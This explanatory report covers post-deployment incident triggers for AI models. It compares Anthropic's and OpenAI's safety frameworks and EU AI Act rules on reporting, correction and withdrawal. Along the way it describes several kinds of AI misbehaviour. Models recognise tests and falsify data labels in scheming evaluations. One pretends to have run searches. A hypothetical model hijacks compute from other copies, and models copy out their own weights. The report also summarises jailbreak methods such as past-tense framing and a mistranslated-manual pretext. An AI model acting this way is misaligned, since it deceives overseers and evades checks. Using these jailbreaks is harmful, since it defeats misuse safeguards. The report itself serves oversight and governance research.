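# Incident triggers and pause conditions for deployed AI models

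## What a post-deployment trigger is and why one is needed

An incident trigger for an AI model is a rule, written before anything has gone wrong, that ties an observation about a deployed model to a decision to limit, replace or withdraw it. Deployment includes answering the public, running inside other firms' products and writing code for the developer's own staff. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their large models before releasing them, but sooner or later someone notices something that the tests did not show. The model may delete files that nobody asked it to delete, fraudsters may find a use for it, or it may turn out to be far better at breaking into computers than its developer believed. With a trigger in place, staff do not have to debate the response from scratch while the model is still running.

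A complete trigger has five parts: a signal, a threshold, a decision-maker, an action and a return condition. Suppose a company runs an assistant that can send email for its users. Every day an automated checker reads a random sample of 20,000 sessions and counts those in which the assistant sent an email the user had not asked for. That count is the signal, an observation that bears on whether the model is safe to keep running. The threshold is the level at which the company has to respond, say ten such sessions in one day's sample. The decision-maker is the safety engineer on duty, who can act without anyone's permission. The action is to switch off the email tool for every user within the hour and leave the rest of the assistant running. The return condition is what the company must show before it restores the tool, in this case that its engineers have found the cause and that a corrected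 version sent no more than five unrequested emails in 100,000 replayed sessions.

A rule without a threshold doesn't specify what count requires action. If the rule doesn't name a decision-maker, the engineer waits for her manager, and the manager waits for a meeting. Without a return condition, customer complaints may bring the tool back whether or not anyone has fixed it. The signal can also be a single credible report of a very serious event, in which case the threshold is a type of event rather than a number.

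### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Post-deployment triggers are needed partly because tests before release are too small to reliably catch rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a model fails on any one query with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten million, a test of a thousand queries has about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding the failure, and even a test of a million would miss it about nine times in ten. At a billion queries a day, the model would fail about a hundred times a day.

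Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, offer a partial remedy. They sample many answers to each test query and record what share show the bad behaviour, since a query that the model refuses 99 times may still succeed on the hundredth. The highest shares grow regularly as the number of queries rises, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. Forecasts from 900 queries about what would happen in 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. However, the method has worked across three orders of magnitude at most, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones spans six. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

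Researchers at OpenAI have worked on that last assumption by making the test look like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they compared the rate of bad behaviour in these replies with the rate in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. A catastrophic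 failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is harder to forecast, because a simulation of one million would be unlikely to contain it.

Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will do with new tools, and a model can become more dangerous without changing itself. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how, after release, other people find ways to connect the model to outside software, run it as an agent that works through long tasks by itself, or generate better prompts automatically. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company makes the seemingly trivial change of raising the number of prompts that users may send per hour. Home-made agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can then run without a break, and before long somebody is using them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

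Some people also set out to misuse the model and change their methods until something works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Other attackers split a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps. The success rate of such attacks had been falling but was still relatively high when the report was written in February 2026. Testers can try the attacks they know about at the time, but after release many more people keep looking for new ones for as long as the model is available.

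The most awkward problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, measures this ability by having models judge transcripts of both kinds. Twelve models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Traditional safety tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions.

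The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are under test, it has little effect on their behaviour. But *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single sentence announcing an alignment test changed the judgements about war made by models from 13 developer families. Both results may well be right, because an announcement is a much more explicit cue than a model's own guess.

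A good score on a pre-release test can be weak evidence about a model's alignment. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception before their release, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over three days in 2026. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. When a test result is this uninformative, the model's behavior after deployment matters more.

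Developers do revise their risk assessments in response to later events. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A trigger differs from this kind of revision in that the company commits in advance to how it will respond to such events.

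### Gates, capability thresholds and triggers

A trigger is a safety rule that fires on what people observe once a model is in use. It is easily confused with two other kinds of safety rule, gates and capability thresholds. A gate is a condition that a developer must meet before releasing a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability, found by testing, at which the developer has to take stronger precautions. For instance, version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if it found that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

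The rules overlap in practice, which is why people confuse them. Developers often base a gate on a capability threshold. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, for example, the company was not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. A developer can also repeat its capability tests on a model already on the market, and a bad result can serve as the signal for a trigger.

The difference between a gate, a capability threshold and a trigger matters when the tests were wrong. A model might pass every test for help with biological weapons, and months later a police investigation might find that a user got working instructions from it. The gate can't help because the model has already been released. The capability threshold may not apply either, if it depends on test results that haven't changed. Only a trigger obliges anyone to act immediately. A company can therefore have detailed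 capability thresholds and still have no agreed response to an incident. Developers' frameworks also vary in what actions they attach to their thresholds.

### Hosted models and published weights

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model, as it does with most commercial products. The model runs on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can therefore filter the model's answers, replace the model with another version, or switch it off for everyone at once.

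OpenAI's releases show both situations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the company's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model. After the release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI rolled it back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights for anyone to download, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A site can make a model much harder to get by no longer offering it, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

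Publishing the weights weakens the other parts of a trigger as well. Nobody can monitor all the copies centrally, so the signal is incomplete. Users can turn off any filters that came with the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have altered for that purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that if the developer later corrects a fault, the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

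Open weights have real advantages, above all for independent research, and none of this shows that companies should never publish them. But most of the caution has to come before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Casper and colleagues discuss the option of a staged release, in which the developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change its plans before it publishes the weights. During the partial-access stage, a trigger works as it would for any hosted model.

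Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it, though. Someone may steal the weights, or a business partner may hold its own copy, in which case the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to carry out the developer's decisions.

### The first full plan: deployment corrections

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams published the first full treatment of what a developer should do about a dangerous model after release, through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had found very little public work on the question. They called the available actions "deployment corrections", which range from blocking a single user to shutting the model down. Their plan covers only models whose developers control access, because the measures are largely unenforceable on open models. They borrowed the procedure from computer security, particularly a 2012 guide to handling incidents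 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The procedure has four stages. In preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, sets its triggers, decides who has authority, and arranges substitutes for customers who cannot safely do without the model. In monitoring and analysis, it collects data on the model in use and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, staff contain the damage and then address the cause, while also alerting the authorities and customers. In recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether the model can return and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues wanted "an extremely high bar" for bringing back a model shown to be capable of catastrophic failure.

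An invented case in the paper illustrates the stages. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to a company's model start to get answers unrelated to the question, and over the next hour the share climbs to 30%. A copy of the model, set to work on a universal antiviral drug, has been hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power. This triggers an automatic limit the company had prepared, which closes the service to all but a short list of essential customers when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. By five, the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, and the essential customers are still getting faulty answers. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and orders a full shutdown on her own authority. Tests show only afterwards that the model itself caused the problem, and the company withdraws it and holds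 back earlier versions until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

In this story, only about a tenth of the faulty answers reach a human reader, because the rest go straight into other software. Even if every reader complained, complaints would not reach 3% of all responses until the real fault rate had reached 30%, so the company's trigger would have fired late. O'Brien and colleagues do not dwell on this problem.

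The paper's short worked example of a trigger concerns biological weapons. If there is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem. The example includes a signal, a threshold, an action and a rough return condition, but does not specify who decides. O'Brien and colleagues treated the division of authority as outside their scope. Their open questions include when automatic corrections should fire and what a company should have to show before it redeploys a model.

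Official guidance has since adopted part of the plan. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both NIST's profile for generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models call for monitoring after release. Common practice has changed more slowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no standard way of classifying AI incidents and no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, almost three years after the deployment corrections paper, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described the response to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

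## What developers' frameworks say about a model already released

The big AI developers publish their safety rules in documents usually called frameworks, which describe the severe dangers each company looks for in its models and the precautions it will take. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Both focus mainly on the decision to release a model, and only a handful of their clauses cover what the company must do if the model looks dangerous once people are using it. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since published their own frameworks, which may treat released models differently.

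The frameworks are also tied to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to define the level of severe risk they would find intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists these commitments among those it helps the company keep. Before the follow-up summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described its own voluntary commitments. It mentioned safety teams that monitor how models behave in use and take enforcement action "when needed", a condition that a trigger would specify.

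### Anthropic's 2025 policy: replace the model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contained a firmer duty to act on a released model than either company's current framework does. It paired capability thresholds with increasingly strong sets of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). The baseline was ASL-2, and the next level, ASL-3, had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from theft by most non-state attackers. A model that crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3.

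Whenever Anthropic decided that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards but could not put them in place immediately, it had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler than ASL-3 but gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples were blocking certain answers, sending questions in a dangerous field to a less capable model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

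If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. Anthropic could redeploy the model once the company could meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. It expected to need this step rarely, because interim measures would usually be available. Even so, the clause did not let Anthropic keep a model deployed on the grounds that withdrawing it was too costly.

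This duty could apply to a model already on the market because Anthropic had promised to reassess existing models "as needed". It had to carry out a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable on automated tests, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. Ideally, testing and the decision that followed would take about a month. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule is unusual in these documents, and it is important when evidence is thin.

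The weakness was that all these routes depended on capability tests. If the police reported that a customer had used the model to plan an attack, the officer could order a new assessment but did not have to. Other parts of the policy were more relevant to incidents. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get past a model's safeguards) quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating "within the accepted risk range", and to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If it could no longer show that they met the standard, it had to restrict deployment.

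Anthropic also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for severe jailbreaks and other weaknesses in released models, including restricting access in emergencies it could not handle otherwise. The policy did not specify who would declare an emergency or on what evidence.

### Anthropic's policy since 2026: reports and a freedom to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from scratch. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that kind of unilateral commitment, arguing that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer while others carried on. Four smaller revisions followed, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the latest, version 3.4 of July 2026, as current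 on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause that obliges the company to withdraw or replace a released model. It also omits the earlier promise to prepare and rehearse procedures for incidents. Anthropic may still have such procedures. The company states that it deals with legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, and a safety team can have a good emergency plan that its employer never publishes. But on either point, outsiders can no longer check the company's conduct against a commitment in the policy.

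Anthropic's main instrument is now the Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic has to describe the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains despite them. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans", and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

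Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that had passed its capability tests could go on for some time without anyone publicly reconsidering the overall risk it posed. Now Anthropic must reconsider every released model at least twice a year, and evidence about behaviour counts alongside evidence about capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes dozens of pages to the danger of misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend). It makes its case in eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the analysis could be mistaken. For example, models might be better at recognising tests than the company believes, or their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

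These admitted weaknesses would make good triggers. Anthropic could have committed to restricting its models if outside researchers showed that the models recognised tests more often than a certain rate, and to keeping the restrictions until it had redone the analysis. The policy does not require Anthropic to link admitted weaknesses to actions in this way.

The timetable is also slow for an emergency. A report describes the situation on a "coverage date" that may fall up to 30 days before publication. If a serious incident happens the day after that date and the next report appears six months after the current one, about seven months can pass before the regular cycle requires Anthropic to account for it. The policy requires earlier publications, called off-cycle updates, in two cases. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already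 analysed in public, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. Neither rule requires an update after an incident involving a model that is already public.

The company can always act sooner than its commitments require. In version 3.4, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where none of its specific commitments applies. Those commitments mostly concern what competitors are doing. Anthropic (2026) introduced similar wording in April and explained that it was only clarifying a freedom it already had. With this wording, nobody at the company can argue that the policy forbids a pause, but the company could still consider one and decide against it without breaking its word.

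Anthropic has shown that it will hold models back voluntarily. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This is evidence of restraint, but delaying a release is a different decision from withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use every day. Delaying is probably easier, because customers cannot have built their products on a model they have never had.

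### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: check and review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

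Much of OpenAI's framework consists of gates, some of which apply to models already released. OpenAI has to repeat the process if the earlier safety reports no longer fit after a significant change to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. It also has to do so if an incremental update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The company treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model, and it promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

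These provisions deal well with changes that OpenAI makes itself. They would cover the hypothetical company in *Deployment corrections* that raised its hourly limit on prompts, if someone there recognised the change as significant. They help less when the danger comes from outside the company, as when criminals discover a new jailbreak.

OpenAI's framework has one sentence on models already released. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is a partial trigger, since it names a signal and a rough threshold, but the required action is only a review. The clause does not require OpenAI to restrict the model during the review and sets no deadline for completing it. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different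 conditions of use, and it will "strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

This restraint is reasonable because hospitals, software firms and many others may rely on a released model, and cutting them off over a mistaken report would itself do harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy also preferred measures that customers would hardly notice, but the company first had to find a measure that gave the same assurance as the full safeguards before it could consider convenience. OpenAI's clause lets the company weigh safety and disruption together, without fixing the result in advance.

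OpenAI's framework also covers only very large harms. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Few of the incidents that lead companies to restrict a model approach that scale. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025 did not fall into any of the framework's three categories. Anthropic's policy is similarly limited to catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to the company's rules for users. Both companies therefore rely mainly on procedures outside these two documents to handle everyday harms.

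### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: an incident plan

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says its older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it covers released models in more detail.

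One provision in OpenAI's framework resembles a trigger written in advance. When the company decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it documents its reasons, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Suppose it accepts a model's hacking ability because only vetted security firms can use the strongest version. One obvious condition to document is outsiders gaining access to those firms' accounts. If staff write this down before release, they won't have to argue later about whether stolen passwords undermine the justification.

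However, the framework does not list the conditions for any particular model or specify what happens to the model when one is met. The closest provision applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting a model's risks, it will carry out a new risk assessment and then update the model's safety report as appropriate. The framework also states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds further safeguards. Someone could read this as a duty to take such a model down, but it reads more naturally as a condition for release.

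OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or a more capable model is due in less than a month. The first exception is odd because criminals can learn to use abilities a model has always had, so OpenAI could skip the update even if the model's risk had doubled. It would then have to notice the problem through the rule about undermined justifications. The third exception would apply even if the older model stayed in service for another year.

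OpenAI handles incidents under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework summarises. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's services. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, assess its severity and alert the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact and, "if necessary", act to contain the problem. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term solutions and may hold a retrospective to record the lessons. It also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident.

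The list of channels is good because outsiders have several ways to report a problem, so OpenAI does not depend on its own detectors alone. But the summary leaves out the severity levels and which of them would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw a model. The full plan may well include both. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this private, because an attacker who knew that 50 suspicious sessions a day would set off an alarm could stop at 49. It's harder to see how publishing the list of possible actions, or the job title of the person who can order a shutdown, would help an attacker.

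The gap matters most for harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI considers these risks better suited to monitoring after release than to testing before it, and it relies on what it learns after release more here than in any other category. The framework defines three tiers of capability for each of its other risk categories, but its approach to manipulation is still "exploratory" and has no tiers yet. The public therefore has less idea than in other categories of what finding would make OpenAI act.

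### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

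The most concrete change was to monitoring. New detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Constantin estimates that they require roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI made them compulsory for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on all models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The 30-minute target is far more precise than "promptly", but it applies to noticing a problem and doesn't cover how soon someone must then stop the model.

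In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI made the designation under the framework it was still rewriting, and described the safeguards Astra would need in the same announcement. The company was therefore writing its rule for the most dangerous class of model when it already had such a model and wanted to release it. Those are poor conditions for writing a strict rule, although OpenAI at least knew by then what the model could do.

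OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December, but it has published pieces that may become part of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and includes early guidelines for investigating incidents of misalignment. OpenAI wrote there that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. By then the company was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Better monitoring gives OpenAI more and earlier signals, but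 the 2025 sentence about checking and reviewing safeguards is still the Preparedness Framework's main rule for a released model whose safeguards seem to be failing.

### The clauses side by side

For each document, the table gives the main clause or procedure that applies to a released model. A dash means that the published text does not specify that part of the trigger.

| Document | Signal | Threshold | Decision-maker | Action | Deadline | Return condition |
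|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | Capability assessment of a new or existing model | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below a capability threshold, and ASL-3 safeguards are not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Interim measures; if these are inadequate, replace the model with a less capable one | "Promptly" | Anthropic can meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment |
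| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Any evidence considered in a Risk Report | — | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — (free to pause) | — (reports every 3–6 months) | — |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | "Reasonable evidence" | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Check the evidence and review the safeguards | — | — |
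| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Warnings from monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press | — (left to the response plan) | Response teams, without named roles | Investigate; contain the incident "if necessary" | — (legal deadlines for reporting only) | — |

The only row without a dash is for a policy that Anthropic has replaced, and that policy gives its deadline only as an adverb. None of the current documents includes a condition for returning a model to service. Like the missing thresholds, this omission affects the decision to switch a model off, because a manager who doesn't know what it would take to bring the model back has good reason to hesitate.

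### One clause applied to an invented incident

Suppose a developer has adopted OpenAI's 2025 clause word for word and released a model with High capability in biology, protected by a filter. In testing, the filter stopped 99% of a large set of attack prompts, and the developer's safety report gives that figure as the expected performance. A university researcher then gets usable answers about growing a dangerous pathogen in 7 of 20 attempts by presenting her requests as corrections to a badly translated laboratory manual, and she reports this to the developer. The developer finds in its logs that 41 accounts have used similar phrasing over the past nine days.

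Someone has to decide whether this is "reasonable evidence". Twenty attempts is a small sample, and 7 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The 41 accounts could belong to terrorists, other researchers, or students who really do have a badly translated manual. Two engineers could both read the clause correctly and still disagree, with one raising the alarm immediately and the other asking for 200 more attempts first.

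It is just as unclear whether the filter is "not working as expected." If 1% of all attack attempts use the new phrasing and 35% of those succeed, the filter still stops about 98.7% of attacks overall, close to the 99% in the report. But a person who knows the new phrasing has a nearly 90% chance of getting at least one usable answer in five independent attempts. For a weapon that could kill thousands, this informed attacker is surely the one to worry about, but the company could cite the overall average as evidence that the filter is working almost as expected without breaking its own rule.

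The developer must then check the information. Repeating the researcher's experiment might take an afternoon, but finding out who is behind the 41 accounts and what they did with the answers could take weeks. The clause does not specify how much of this checking must be done before the review begins, and the model may keep answering biology questions in the meantime.

At the review, one manager wants to block questions about pathogens that evening for everyone except vetted biologists. Another wants to suspend the 41 accounts, retrain the filter by Friday and leave other users alone. The second plan is more targeted and less disruptive, which counts in its favour under the framework if it reduces the risk enough. But it leaves the trick available until Friday to anyone who opens a new account. Either plan would comply with the clause, as would a review that concluded ten days later that the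 safeguards had been sufficient all along.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would also have had to judge whether it could still fix jailbreaks quickly enough to meet the ASL-3 standard. But if it decided it could not, it would have needed an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the whole subject. If it had no such measure, it would have had to replace the model.

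Under version 3.4, Anthropic would still have to repair the filter, because it has committed to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the existing ones. During the repair, it could block the subject, withdraw the model, or leave the model running. The policy sets no deadline for the repair.

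## What laws require after an incident

The frameworks leave most decisions about a released model to its developer. A law can take away some of that discretion by requiring the developer to report an incident or correct the fault behind it, or by giving a public authority the power to stop the model. Without such requirements working together, a developer can report an incident on time and leave the model running, or repair a fault without telling any regulator. The laws passed so far set reporting deadlines in days or even hours, but they are much vaguer about correcting faults and stopping models. When the US government forced two leading models out of service in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had not designed for AI incidents.

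### Reporting in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report only a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment (Springlex, 2024). In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and the staff restore them from a backup before anyone needs them, the reporting duty probably does not apply to this near miss.

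The Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires these providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. They must also report, without undue delay, "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

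"Without undue delay" could mean almost anything, so the EU's Code of Practice replaces it with numbers. The Code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant ones have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, whose drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

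| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the provider learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 |

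A provider gets twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach. A likely reason is that stolen weights or a failing power grid can keep causing damage that the authorities might still limit. The cybersecurity row goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches.

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, and what the provider has done or plans to do in response. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

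Signatories also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, where notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice. If it does not, companies will have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

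### Correcting and stopping in the European Union

The Code also contains something close to a trigger for a released model. Before release, a provider must explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has similar wording, taken from this requirement. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the provider must update its report and carry out a new risk assessment. A serious incident or near miss can also require this, even if it involved a similar model from another company. If the provider then finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" and add safeguards before it proceeds.

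This is firmer than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's current frameworks because withdrawal is explicitly among the required responses. But the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model still meets them. Under the Code, the update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", and the provider doesn't have to restrict the model in the meantime. A provider acting in good faith could therefore spend two months on the assessment while the model stays in full use.

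The European Commission can step in if the provider's own response is inadequate. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". In EU product law, withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. Under *Article 101*, a provider that fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could be up to €600 million.

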